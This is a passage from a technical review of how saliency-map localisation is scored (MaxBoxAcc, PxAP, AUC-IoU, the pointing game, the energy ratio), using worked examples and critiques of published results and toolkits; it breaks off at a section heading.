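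- CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, produces a CAM for the name of the class. Otsu's method thresholds this map, and the largest resulting box becomes the pseudo-box.

Selective Search and the RPN output many boxes per image. Murtaza and colleagues keep the top 20% by score, discard those that miss the peak of a classifier's CAM, and take the remaining box with the strongest classifier response. On CUB, the mean IoU between the final pseudo-boxes and the manual boxes is 71.2% for the RPN, 68.8% for CLIP and 40.0% for Selective Search. On ImageNet, it is 61.1% for the RPN, 64.4% for CLIP and 45.1% for Selective Search.

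They then trained eight localisation methods from 2016 to 2023. They used the pseudo-boxes to choose which trained model to keep and which τ to use, and applied that τ unchanged to the test images. The table compares the resulting MaxBoxAcc, in per cent, with the scores from the usual practice of picking the best training settings and τ on the test set. SCM is the method of Bai, Zhang and colleagues, and SAT is a transformer-based method from 2023.

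| Method and dataset | Chosen on test set | RPN | CLIP | Selective Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, CUB | 70.40 | 68.93 | 67.98 | 22.79 |
| ADL, CUB | 76.63 | 75.85 | 74.73 | 22.21 |
| SCM, CUB | 91.56 | 92.00 | 92.16 | 22.02 |
| SAT, CUB | 92.14 | 91.71 | 89.93 | 28.04 |
| CAM, ImageNet | 64.06 | 62.89 | 63.88 | 45.91 |
| ADL, ImageNet | 65.11 | 62.30 | 65.04 | 47.09 |
| SCM, ImageNet | 61.76 | 60.21 | 61.38 | 49.27 |
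| SAT, ImageNet | 70.12 | 64.78 | 69.05 | 57.06 |

With pseudo-boxes from the RPN or CLIP, every score stays within three points of the test-set figure except SAT's on ImageNet, which drops 5.3 points with the RPN. SCM scores slightly higher on CUB with pseudo-boxes, which can happen because changing the boxes can change which trained model is kept.

Selective Search boxes give poor results, mostly because of the threshold. Using them both to select the CAM model and to set τ on CUB gives a score of 22.8%, but setting τ with the test boxes instead raises it to 61.2%. This is probably because selecting a model only requires ranking models correctly, whereas the best τ depends directly on box size. Boxes that are consistently too large would lower τ for every image. Murtaza and colleagues don't test this explanation. They found that randomly distorting the manual boxes by up to half their size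 hardly affected model selection, but random errors partly cancel out, unlike systematic errors in box size.

Choosing τ on the test boxes instead of on held-out images with manual boxes inflates CAM's score by only 0.9 points on CUB and 0.2 on ImageNet. A small difference is expected, since τ is a single number fitted to thousands of images, but the inflation could be larger on a test set of one or two hundred.

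Murtaza and colleagues warn of a large drop in scores, which comes from having no bounding boxes at all. When class labels are used to choose the model and Otsu's method to set the threshold, CAM scores only 29.4% on CUB. Most of this loss seems to come from the threshold, because models chosen with class labels still reach 67.0% when the test boxes are used to set it.

Pseudo-boxes are a good substitute when they are accurate enough, but they aren't independent of the maps being evaluated. A CAM helps to select them, and the CLIP boxes are thresholded CAMs. Murtaza and colleagues found that CAM scored higher against the CLIP boxes than against the manual ones. Agreement with pseudo-boxes may therefore be useful for choosing τ, but it shouldn't be treated as a measure of accuracy. The RPN needs no manual boxes for the new dataset only because it was trained on many from earlier datasets.

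Murtaza and colleagues also recommend reporting the plain box IoU, because scoring each box as simply right or wrong loses information even when τ is optimised. In their runs on CUB, CAM has a MaxBoxAcc of 70.4% and a mean IoU of 56.7%, and SAT has 92.1% and 73.7%. On ImageNet, CAM has a higher MaxBoxAcc than HaS (64.1% against 63.8%) but a lower mean IoU (57.9% against 58.5%).

### Pixel average precision

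When masks are available, Choe and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold altogether. At each τ they compute precision, the share of highlighted pixels that are on the object, and recall, the share of the object's pixels that are highlighted. Lowering τ raises recall, usually at some cost in precision. Pixel average precision, or PxAP, averages the precision over these gains in recall:

$$\text{PxAP}=\sum_{l}\text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big[\text{Rec}(\tau_l)-\text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big]$$

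Here the thresholds $\tau_1,\tau_2,\dots$ run from high to low, and recall starts at zero.

In the 10 by 10 example, the object's mask has 18 pixels. The twelve most salient pixels are all on it, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 12/18. Lowering τ to 0.3 adds twelve pixels, four of them on the mask, which brings precision to 16/24 and recall to 16/18. At τ = 0.05 everything is highlighted, precision is 18/100, and recall is 1. The result is

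$$\text{PxAP}=\tfrac{12}{18}\times1+\tfrac{4}{18}\times0.667+\tfrac{2}{18}\times0.18=0.835$$

Squaring all the values in a single map or taking their square roots does not change its PxAP, because the score depends only on how the pixels rank by value.

PxAP depends on how much of the image the object fills. A random map highlights object and background at the same rate, so its precision at every threshold, and therefore its PxAP, is close to the object's share of the image, which is 0.18 in the example. A map with the same value everywhere scores exactly 0.18, since it highlights either nothing or the whole image. If the object filled 60% of the image, both maps would score about 0.6. A PxAP of 0.7 would therefore be excellent on the first image but only a little better than chance on the second.

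For more than one image, Choe and colleagues pool the pixels of all images of a class, compute PxAP on the pool, and take the mean over classes. An image with a large object counts for more than one with a small object because it contributes more object pixels to the pool. Values from different images also have to be comparable, so normalisation matters again.

Suppose two images have 100 pixels each, 20 of them on the object. In the first map the object is at 1.0 and the background at 0.5. In the second, half the object is at 1.0, the other half at 0.4, and the background at 0. Each map ranks every object pixel above every background pixel, so each has a PxAP of 1 on its own. Pool them, and the 80 background pixels of the first map come before the 0.4 pixels of the second. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 30/40, but it is 40/120 when the last ten object pixels enter, and PxAP falls to

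$$\tfrac{30}{40}\times1+\tfrac{10}{40}\times\tfrac{40}{120}=0.833$$

Max normalisation makes no difference, since both maps already peak at 1. Min-max normalisation moves the first map's background from 0.5 to 0, which brings the pooled PxAP back to 1, even though neither map separates object from background any better than before.

MaxBoxAcc and MaxBoxAccV2 have the same weakness because one τ serves all images. Squaring every map in a dataset changes none of these scores, since the best τ becomes its square, but rescaling each map by a different amount can change all of them. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) argues that its improvements can't depend on the choice of threshold, because MaxBoxAccV2 and PxAP both use the best one. MaxBoxAccV2 does, but PxAP covers all thresholds. The paper proposes a new way of normalising maps, with a percentile tuned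 on annotated images. If this raises the scores, they still depend on how a map is processed before thresholding.

### Averaging IoU over thresholds

Aksoy, whose seven methods changed places as τ moved from 0.3 to 0.7, proposes the area under the IoU curve as the remedy. The method computes CAM IoU for each image at 19 evenly spaced thresholds and integrates:

$$\text{AUC-IoU}=\int_{0.05}^{0.95}\text{IoU}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

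Integrating IoU over the threshold τ scores each image separately, so pooling isn't a problem, but the result depends on how the map's values are scaled. IoU changes only when τ passes the value of some pixel, so the integral is a sum of IoUs, each multiplied by the gap between two consecutive pixel values in sorted order. Rescaling the map so that a gap widens gives more weight to the IoU in that gap.

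For the example map and its box, IoU is 0.581 for τ between 0.05 and 0.3, 0.480 up to 0.6, and 0.160 above that. Dividing the integral by the width of the range, 0.9, gives the average:

$$\frac{0.25\times0.581+0.30\times0.480+0.35\times0.160}{0.9}=0.384$$

If every value is squared, the gaps become 0.04, 0.27 and 0.59. The low IoU of 0.160 then covers most of the range, and the average drops to 0.275. Taking square roots instead raises the average to 0.410. The best IoU is 0.581 in all three cases.

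The average IoU across thresholds can never exceed the best IoU, but a map with only two values can reach that limit. Setting the 24 highest pixels of the example to 1 and the rest to 0 gives an IoU of 0.581 at every threshold, and so an average of 0.581. This raises the average by half, even though it discards information.

Aksoy's ranking by AUC-IoU puts XRAI first (0.184), followed by LIME (0.141), SmoothGrad IG (0.117) and Grad-CAM (0.115). LIME's second place calls for caution. SmoothGrad IG and Grad-CAM beat it at τ = 0.3 but score lower on average across thresholds because their values are more spread out, whereas LIME's maps are nearly binary and keep the same IoU as the threshold changes. Whether that makes LIME the better method depends on whether the map needs to work at high thresholds. XRAI's first place is safer because it also leads at τ = 0.3.

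Aksoy's comparison of AUC-IoU with IoU at a single threshold also contains an error. The integral isn't divided by its width of 0.9, so a map with a constant IoU scores 0.9 times that IoU. For LIME this gives 0.1565 × 0.9 = 0.141, exactly the reported score. Aksoy reports a statistically significant difference of −10.0% at all three thresholds, but the missing division accounts for all of it. The error affects the other methods too. Dividing by 0.9 changes Grad-CAM's difference at τ = 0.5 from −9.5% to +0.6%. The ranking by AUC-IoU is unaffected because every method's score is reduced by the same 10%. But a perfect two-valued map would score 0.9 rather than 1, and AUC-IoU can't be compared with an ordinary IoU without first dividing it by 0.9.

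### Highlighting as many pixels as the object has

Both the threshold and the scale disappear if the number of highlighted pixels is fixed in advance. The fairest number, it might seem, is the size of the annotation. Let the annotation have $K$ pixels, highlight the $K$ most salient pixels of the map, and let $p$ be the share of them that fall on the annotation. Since both regions have $K$ pixels, precision and recall are both $p$. The regions share $pK$ pixels and together cover $2K-pK$, so

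$$\text{IoU}=\frac{pK}{2K-pK}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

The example's box has 25 pixels, so the score uses the 25 highest-valued pixels. Of these, 24 have values of 0.3 or more, and 18 of those 24 are in the box. The last is one of 76 pixels tied at 0.05. If it is outside the box, $p$ is 0.72 and IoU is 0.563; if it is inside, $p$ is 0.76 and IoU is 0.613. Apart from such ties, only the order of the pixels within the image matters, so squaring the values or changing the normalisation has no effect.

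The drawback is that the scoring uses the object's size, which it takes from the annotation. It might highlight 25 pixels in one image and 2,500 in the next, but a user looking at a new image would not know how many to highlight. A map that ranks the object's pixels above all others can get a perfect score even if it gives no hint of where the object ends.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use this cut on electrical signals instead of images. Their networks recognise 15 kinds of disturbance in a voltage waveform, such as a sag or a spike, and each map has a score for every moment. The waveforms are synthetic, so the researchers know exactly which moments are disturbed. They argue that matching the size makes IoU measure where the highlighted region is, not how large it is.

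That holds only when enough of the waveform is undisturbed for a method to choose the wrong moments. Eight of the 15 kinds of disturbance fill nearly the whole waveform, and almost every method gets an IoU of about 0.997 on them. Such a score is little evidence of accurate localisation. If 639 of 640 moments are disturbed, any choice of 639 moments includes at least 638 of them, so the lowest possible IoU is 638/640 = 0.997. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and also report the mean over the other seven kinds. Averaging the maps of five networks raises IoU from 0.651 to 0.671 over all 15 kinds, and from 0.257 to 0.299 over those seven. Including the eight easy kinds therefore cuts the measured gain by about half and greatly inflates both scores.

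Even with the size matched, which method is best depends on the score. Occlusion covers up part of the signal and records how the class probability changes. On the seven harder kinds, it has the highest IoU, 0.300 against 0.225 for LIME and 0.196 for Grad-CAM, but the lowest energy ratio, 0.147 against 0.409 for LIME and 0.398 for Grad-CAM. Faint saliency spread over the rest of the signal lowers the energy ratio but doesn't affect IoU as long as it ranks below the disturbance.

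Relevance rank accuracy, an older score from Arras and colleagues, uses the same cut. It takes the $K$ most salient pixels and reports the share that lie on the object's mask, which is $p$. For one image, it gives the same information as size-matched IoU. Over several images, two methods with the same mean rank accuracy can have different mean IoUs, because IoU is $p/(2-p)$, which rises faster at high $p$. For example, a method with $p$ = 0.5 on two images and a method with $p$ = 0 on one and 1 on the other both have a mean rank accuracy of 0.5, but their mean IoUs are 0.333 and 0.5.

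Arras and colleagues prefer both rank accuracy and the energy ratio to IoU because the saliency needn't cover the whole object. This reason is weaker for rank accuracy, which reaches 1 only if the top $K$ pixels are the object's $K$ pixels. If a map is zero except for four pixels on a 25-pixel object, its rank accuracy depends on which 21 of the tied zeros the software happens to select.

### What each score removes and keeps

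| Score | What it removes | What it still depends on | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBoxAcc | A fixed τ | Normalisation of each image; δ = 0.5; the largest-region rule | Boxes on the test images, also used to set τ |
| MaxBoxAccV2 | A fixed τ, a single δ and the largest-region rule | Normalisation of each image; a separate τ for each δ; a region picked by the annotation | Boxes on the test images, also used to set τ and pick the region |
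| MaxBoxAcc with τ from pseudo-boxes | The use of test boxes to set τ | Quality of the pseudo-boxes; normalisation; δ | Class labels and a box generator for tuning; test boxes only for scoring |
| PxAP | Any single τ | The object's share of the image; normalisation, once images are pooled | Masks |
| AUC-IoU | Any single τ | How the map spreads its values; the range of τ; division by its width | Masks or boxes |
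| Size-matched IoU and relevance rank accuracy | τ and the scale of the map | The object's share of the image; ties | Masks or boxes, also used to set the number of pixels |

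## What pointing accuracy and energy ratio depend on instead of a threshold

Pointing accuracy and the energy ratio avoid the binarisation threshold, but both depend on other settings, and papers often leave these out.

### One pixel decides a hit

If every pixel in the example map except the top four rises to 0.99, the map is still a hit, but it becomes almost flat and its energy ratio falls from 0.676 to 0.250. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) complain in *CAMERAS* that the pointing game is largely insensitive to how precise a map is. The advantage is that the peak stays in the same place under any rescaling that keeps the pixels in order, such as squaring the values or subtracting the minimum.

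Changing a single pixel can also flip the pointing result. If one of the 0.3 pixels just outside the box rises to 1.01, the map becomes a miss (with no tolerance margin), while its energy ratio only drops to 0.648 and its CAM IoU at τ = 0.2 stays at 0.581. So when a map has two nearly equal peaks, one on the object and one off it, the pointing result can depend on details such as how the software enlarged the map.

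Many of these flips cancel out over thousands of images, but some difference remains. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compares maps computed in two slightly different ways at several layers of two networks. The pixel rankings of the two versions had correlations between 0.94 and 0.99, but their pointing accuracies differed by 0.53 points on average. A lead of half a point is therefore weak evidence that one method points better than another.

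### The 15-pixel margin

Zhang and colleagues added their tolerance margin to accommodate CAM, whose maps had only 7 cells along the shorter side. They resized that side of each image to 224 pixels, so each cell covered 32 pixels. Jalwana and colleagues point out that when a 7 by 7 map is enlarged to 224 by 224, 99.9% of the values come from interpolation.

With bilinear enlargement, the map's peak always lies next to the centre of a cell, and the centres are 32 pixels apart. An object 20 pixels wide can fit between them, and the peak then misses it however well the network located it. With a margin of 15 pixels, about half a cell, at least one centre is close enough to the object to count as a hit.

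The cost is that small objects become much larger targets. TorchRay, a code library from Facebook that includes the pointing game, draws a disc round the peak and counts a hit if the disc touches the object. The distance has to be less than 15 pixels, so the object gains 14 pixels on each side, plus rounded corners. For a box of $w$ by $h$ pixels that isn't near the edge of the image, the number of peak positions that count as hits is

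$$wh+28(w+h)+640$$

| Object in a 224 by 224 image | Its share of the image | Share that counts as a hit | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 13 times |
| 20 by 20 | 0.8% | 4.3% | 5.4 times |
| 50 by 50 | 5.0% | 11.8% | 2.4 times |
| 100 by 100 | 19.9% | 32.4% | 1.6 times |

The effect also depends on the image resolution. At 448 by 448 pixels, the 20-pixel object measures 40 by 40, and the same margin makes the target only 2.8 times as large as the object. The tests in two papers can therefore differ in difficulty even if both papers report a 15-pixel margin.

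A wide margin also reduces the measured advantage of a finer map, but doesn't eliminate it. CAMERAS combines maps from several enlarged copies of the image. On COCO, it reached 69.9% with ResNet50, compared with 57.3% for Grad-CAM, but its lead with VGG16 was only 1.2 points. Scores at several margins would show how much the margin affects such comparisons.

### Ties between peaks

If the software enlarges a 7 by 7 map by turning each cell into a uniform square, the highest cell becomes 1,024 tied pixels. If the edge of the object runs through that square, the result depends on which pixel the software picks. Many programs take the first in reading order, which is the top left corner. Blending neighbouring cells removes most of these ties, but two separate regions can still tie.

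Some methods produce ties for the highest point by design. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) compute binary masks, which have no single highest point. They add masks of four sizes and blur the sum, with a blur width of 9% of the image's shorter side. The peak then depends on the four sizes and on the blur. They use smaller sizes for COCO because its objects are smaller.

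The method in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) gives every pixel in an image segment the same value. To score it, the paper divides the image into 49 squares, averages the saliency in each, and starts from the square with the highest average. In its version of the pointing game, *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) tests every point above a threshold instead of only the peak. That threshold depends on the share of the map's energy to include.

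Rajabi and Košecká (2024), in *Q-GroundCAM*, counted how often ties make it unclear whether a map's peak is inside the box. They tested models that link text to images, such as BLIP, by making a Grad-CAM map for a phrase and checking whether its peak fell in the box for that phrase. In each map they kept the local peaks above 0.7, except those within 50 pixels of a higher one. They then counted the maps whose highest remaining peaks were exactly equal, with some inside the box and some outside.

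| Dataset | BLIP-base: accuracy | BLIP-base: conflicting ties | BLIP-large: accuracy | BLIP-large: conflicting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K Entities | 60.1% | 2.2% | 71.4% | 6.7% |
| RefCOCO+ test A | 67.9% | 3.5% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| RefCOCO+ test B | 47.0% | 4.1% | 46.7% | 9.2% |

On Flickr30K Entities, BLIP-large would still be ahead even if every tie were broken in BLIP-base's favour. On RefCOCO+ test B, the two models are only 0.25 points apart. Breaking each tie with a fair coin would give that gap a standard deviation of about 0.26 points, so it is too small to rank the models. Always picking the first tied pixel makes the result repeatable, but it favours objects near the top of the image.

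The number of conflicting ties varies a lot between models. A version of CLIP had none on any of the datasets, which Rajabi and Košecká attribute to its image network and to details of how its maps are computed. A version of ALBEF trained with boxes had at most 16 on any dataset. Nobody seems to have published similar counts for other models since. The counts leave out near-ties, which a small change in the map could reverse.

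### Averaging over classes or over images

TorchRay averages pointing accuracy over classes, as Zhang and colleagues do. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) uses TorchRay's margin of 15 pixels but averages over all images. The two averages can differ widely when some classes have many more images than others. Suppose a method hits 810 of 900 dogs and 40 of 100 forks. Its accuracy is 85% over all images, but the mean of the two class accuracies is 65%.

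TorchRay gives a class with no cases an accuracy of zero and includes it in the overall mean, which lowers the score when a small sample lacks some classes. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so if a sample contains only 15 of them and the method scores 80% on each, TorchRay prints a mean of 60%.

### The energy ratio counts every pixel

Rajabi and Košecká want a score that reflects more of the map than its peak. They add up the saliency inside the box, $S_{\text{in}}$, and outside it, $S_{\text{out}}$, take the logarithm of the ratio between them, and apply a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid of $\log x$ is $x/(1+x)$, so

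$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\log\frac{S_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{out}}}\right)=\frac{S_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{in}}+S_{\text{out}}}$$

This is the same measure as the energy ratio. They recommend it as a measure that can be used alone, and it does avoid ties. On Flickr30K Entities, the two BLIP models differ by 11 points in pointing accuracy but have almost the same energy ratio (0.43 and 0.44).

However, faint saliency can add up to a large part of the total. If the example image had another 300 background pixels with a saliency of 0.05 each, the energy ratio would fall from 0.676 to 0.351, although the saliency on the object would be unchanged.

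The scale of the values matters too. None of the changes below alters the order of the pixels:

| Change to the example map | Energy ratio |
|---|---|
| Add 1 to every pixel | 0.309 |
| Take square roots | 0.446 |
| No change | 0.676 |
| Subtract the minimum | 0.866 |
| Square every pixel | 0.913 |

Multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change the energy ratio because the constant cancels, so dividing by the maximum has no effect. Min-max normalisation can change the ratio because it also subtracts the minimum. Subtracting a constant from every pixel, without making any negative, raises the ratio whenever it is above the annotated area fraction (the share of the image that the annotation covers), which is 0.25 here. Adding a constant moves the ratio towards 0.25.

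Raising every pixel to a power $q$ before computing the energy ratio changes how much the highest pixels count. At $q=0$ all pixels are equal, so the ratio is the fraction of the image area that is annotated. As $q$ grows, the highest pixels make up more of the total, and in the limit only they count, as in the pointing game. Squaring therefore raises the score of the example, whose peak is on the object, but would lower the score of a map whose highest pixels are on the background.

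The offset may explain why RISE scored about the same as Grad-CAM on pointing accuracy in one comparison but much lower on energy ratio in another. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the class score. On PASCAL VOC with VGG16, Jalwana and colleagues list a pointing accuracy of 86.9% for RISE and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. *Score-CAM*, by Wang and colleagues, reports energy ratios of 36.3% for RISE and 48.1% for Grad-CAM on ImageNet with the same type of network. Averaging random masks gives nearly every pixel some positive saliency, which would lower RISE's energy ratio a lot if nobody subtracted the minimum first. Grad-CAM's background is often zero already. The images were different, so this is only a likely explanation, but rescoring the RISE maps with the minimum removed would test it.

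### Negative values and empty maps

Suppose a map's positive values on the object add up to 6 and the negative ones to −1, while the background has 4 and −5. There are three ways to calculate the energy ratio:

- Dropping the negative values gives 6/10 = 0.60.
- Making them positive gives 7/16 = 0.44.
- Keeping them gives 5/4 = 1.25, which makes no sense as a share.

If the background's negative values added up to −9 instead, keeping them would make the total zero and the ratio undefined. Dropping negative values is the safest choice if the score is supposed to show where the evidence for the class lies. With absolute values, the score shows where the most influential pixels are, whether they count for or against the class.

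The sign of the saliency values also affects pointing accuracy. *Playing the network backward* (2026) takes absolute values before the pointing game, so the pixel that lowers the class score most can become the peak. For two gradient-based methods, Zhang and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels, and they report that using the mean instead would lower those methods' scores.

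Definitions often don't specify how to treat negative values or the offset. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), for example, defines the energy-based pointing game without a rule for either. Researchers may then choose whatever works best. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), which uses saliency to predict where people look, tried several rules and dropped the negative values because that gave the best results.

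Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine colour channels into one positive map, so they tried ten rules, which differ in how they treat signs and whether they square the values. They state that they report the rule with the best result for each method and score. This keeps an unlucky choice of rule from lowering a method's score, but it also favours methods with more options. A Grad-CAM map is already positive and has one channel, so there was no rule to choose, although Arras and colleagues did try Grad-CAM at three places in the network.

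They also found that some Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere, which makes the energy ratio 0/0, and they discarded those cases. Empty maps could instead be scored as zero. If 10 of 100 maps are empty and the others average 0.60, discarding the empty maps gives 0.60 and scoring them as zero gives 0.54. Discarding can also leave two methods scored on different images. In the pointing game, all pixels of an empty map tie for the peak, so a program that takes the first pixel picks the top left corner, which is usually a miss.

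### What four public toolkits compute

Four public toolkits have a function with "pointing game" or something similar in its name or description, but only two test where the peak is. The table applies their formulas to the example map and its box.

| Toolkit and function | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TorchRay, pointing game | Whether a point is within the margin of the object | Hit |
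| MindSpore XAI, pointing game | The same, using the first of the highest pixels | Hit |
| MindSpore XAI, IoSR | Share of pixels above half the maximum that are in the box | 1.00 |
| InterpretDL, PointGame | Precision, recall and F1 (which combines the two) for pixels above a quarter of the maximum | 0.75, 0.72, 0.73 |
| Microsoft, pointing game | Share of the box's pixels with saliency of at least 0.8 | 0.16 |

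The biggest differences are in the last two rows. InterpretDL cites Zhang and colleagues as the source of its PointGame, but the function doesn't locate the map's peak. It also returns two scores that need no threshold, one of which, average precision, is the same as PxAP for a single map. Microsoft's *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.evaluation.pointing_game* calculates recall at a high threshold, so a peaked map scores badly and a map that is 1.0 everywhere gets a perfect score. It calls this a "high energy pointing game", which is easy to confuse with the energy-based one. Scores from either toolkit aren't comparable with pointing accuracies from other papers.

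TorchRay gives scores close to the original ones. In the table that Jalwana and colleagues made with it, the plain version of Zhang and colleagues' method scores 77.1% on PASCAL VOC with VGG16, and the contrastive version 79.9%, compared with 76.9% and 80.0% originally. TorchRay leaves the choice of the peak to the user, so two people using it can break ties differently. It also skips a class in an image if PASCAL's annotators marked every box of that class as difficult, and a script that keeps those cases may well get a lower score. To score without a margin, the user has to set it to 1, because a hit requires a distance smaller than the margin and a setting of 0 makes every case a miss.

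Huawei's *Source code for mindspore_xai.benchmark.localization* describes a hit as a peak within the bounding box, but the code uses the same disc as TorchRay and fixes the margin at 15 pixels. This margin can greatly inflate scores on small images. In the documentation's example, which has a 10 by 10 object in a 32 by 32 image, 1,012 of the 1,024 possible peaks would count as hits, so a random map would score about 99%.

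The Huawei code also appears to swap the peak's row and column when it draws the disc. For a peak in row 40 and column 180, it would test row 180 and column 40. The swap would raise no error on square images, and it would go unnoticed with objects near the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Running the function on an object in the top right corner would show whether the bug is real. If it is, any pointing accuracy from this version needs recalculating.

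## How loose boxes, tight boxes and masks change the scores

With a tight box, the example map has an energy ratio of 0.676 and a CAM IoU of 0.581 at τ = 0.2. If the annotator had drawn the box one pixel wider on every side, the energy ratio would rise to 0.843 and the CAM IoU would fall to 0.490, even though the map is the same.

The wider box measures 7 by 7 pixels. It covers the six pixels with a value of 0.3 that lie just outside the tight box, plus 18 pixels of faint background. The table also includes the object's pixel mask.

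| Annotation | Pixels | Pointing | Energy ratio | CAM IoU at τ = 0.2 | at τ = 0.5 | at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 18 | Hit | 0.623 | 0.615 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Tight box | 25 | Hit | 0.676 | 0.581 | 0.480 | 0.160 |
| Widened box | 49 | Hit | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.245 | 0.082 |

### What happens when an annotation grows

Pointing accuracy and the energy ratio can never fall when an annotation grows. Suppose annotation $A$ becomes a larger annotation $A'$ that still contains every pixel of $A$. If the map's peak was in $A$, it is also in $A'$, so a hit stays a hit, while a miss may turn into a hit. The energy ratio divides by the positive saliency of the whole map, which doesn't depend on the annotation. Its numerator gains the saliency of the added pixels, and that can't be negative, so

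$$\frac{\sum_{p\in A'}s^+(p)}{\sum_{p}s^+(p)}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{p\in A}s^+(p)}{\sum_{p}s^+(p)}$$

The proof requires non-negative saliency values. If a program includes negative values in the sum, a larger box can have a lower ratio.

This holds for every image, so it also holds for the average over a dataset. A box around the entire image gives every non-empty map a hit and an energy ratio of 1. The 15-pixel margin in the pointing game also enlarges the annotation, so it can raise pointing accuracy but never lower it.

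CAM IoU can move either way. Swapping the highlighted region and the annotation doesn't change IoU, so the rule for lowering the threshold also holds for a growing annotation. Let the two regions share $I$ pixels and together cover $U$, and let the annotation gain $b$ pixels, of which $h$ are highlighted. IoU then rises exactly when

$$\frac{h}{b-h}>\frac{I}{U}$$

A wider box raises IoU only if the ratio of highlighted to unhighlighted pixels in the added strip is higher than the current IoU.

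In the example at τ = 0.2, the strip has 6 highlighted pixels and 18 others, a ratio of 0.33. This is below 0.581, so IoU falls. The wider box would score higher only if at least nine of the strip's 24 pixels were highlighted. At τ = 0.5, no pixels in the strip are highlighted, and IoU drops by about half. At τ = 0.05, the whole image is highlighted, including the strip, and IoU rises from 0.250 to 0.490.

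Loose boxes favour maps that spill over the edge of the object. They lower the CAM IoU of compact maps but don't reduce their energy ratio. If one dataset has looser boxes than another, a method can easily get a higher energy ratio and a lower CAM IoU on it, even though the method works the same way on both.

### How a perfect mask scores against a box

Suppose a map highlights exactly the object's pixels and no others. Its IoU against the mask is 1. Against the tight box, the overlap is the area of the object and the union is the area of the box, so with $M$ for the mask and $T$ for the tight box,

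$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M|}{|T|}=\text{fill ratio}$$

An upright ellipse of width $w$ and height $h$ has an area of $\pi wh/4$, and its box has an area of $wh$, so a perfect map of the ellipse scores $\pi/4$, or about 0.785. A perfect map of a triangle standing on its base scores 0.5, and a perfect map of the object in the example scores 18/25 = 0.72.

The fill ratio can also change when the object turns. A stick of 100 by 10 pixels fills its box when it lies flat. Tilted by 45 degrees, it needs a box about 78 pixels wide and high, and fills only 16.5% of it. A method can mark exactly the pixels of both sticks and still get an average IoU of 0.58 against their boxes.

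The fill ratio isn't an upper limit, because a map can exceed it by highlighting the background in the corners of the box. This can reverse the ranking of two maps. Take one map that highlights exactly the 18 pixels of the example object, and another that highlights the whole tight box:

| Highlighted region | IoU against the mask | Against the tight box | Against the widened box |
|---|---|---|---|
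| The object | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| The whole tight box | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The map of the object shows more accurately where the object is, yet it has the lower CAM IoU against either box. If each map spreads its saliency evenly over its highlighted region, both have an energy ratio of 1 against the tight box. Against the mask, the ratio is still 1 for the map of the object but 0.72 for the other map. Scoring against a box can therefore hide the difference between two maps on the energy ratio and reverse their order on CAM IoU.

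A perfect mask gets a box IoU of 1 whether the object is an ellipse, a triangle or a tilted stick, because the box drawn round the mask is the tight box itself. The fill ratio matters when a score compares highlighted pixels directly with a box, as *Grad-CAM++* does.

### How much a loose box costs

Box IoU still depends on how tightly the annotator drew the box. Let the annotated box extend beyond the tight box on every side by a fraction $e$ of the object's width and height. Each dimension is then $1+2e$ times as large, and a predicted box that fits the object exactly gets

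$$\text{IoU}=\frac{1}{(1+2e)^2}$$

The overlap is 0.83 at $e$ = 0.05, 0.69 at $e$ = 0.1 and 0.44 at $e$ = 0.25. When $e$ exceeds 0.207, the perfect box counts as wrong under the usual overlap criterion of 0.5.

An error of the same number of pixels lowers the score far more for small objects. Two extra pixels on every side reduce the score to 0.69 for an object 20 pixels wide and high, but only to 0.96 for one that is 200 pixels wide and high. A dataset with many small objects can therefore give lower scores than one with mostly large objects, even if the annotators are equally careful.

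For CAM IoU, the effects of shape and looseness multiply. If the box is 10% too wide on every side, a perfect map of an ellipse scores 0.785 × 0.694 = 0.545. A published IoU of 0.55 could come from an excellent map if it was measured against boxes, but against exact masks it would mean that the map misses part of the object or highlights a lot of background.

### The best threshold depends on the annotation

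The example map's CAM IoU against the mask is highest at τ = 0.5, where it reaches 0.667. Against the tight box, τ = 0.2 gives the highest score of the three thresholds in the table. Two researchers could therefore tune τ correctly on the same map and choose different values because one had masks and the other had boxes.

Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.2 adds the twelve pixels at 0.3. Only four of these are in the mask, so the ratio of added pixels inside the mask to those outside is 4/8 = 0.5. This is below the IoU of 0.667 at τ = 0.5, so the score falls. Six of the twelve are in the tight box and all twelve are in the widened box, so both of those scores rise. Against the widened box, highlighting the entire image at τ = 0.05 scores 49/100, slightly higher than the 24/49 at τ = 0.2.

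The best threshold is usually lower for a larger annotation because more of the faint pixels around the object count as correct. A threshold τ tuned on boxes therefore tends to be too low for masks.

The annotation also affects scores that combine every threshold. The example's PxAP is 0.835 against the mask, 0.730 against the tight box and 0.740 against the widened one. Choe and colleagues use PxAP only with masks because boxes don't allow exact pixel precision and recall. At τ = 0.2, for instance, the example's precision is 0.75 against the box but only 0.67 against the mask.

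### How much human annotations differ

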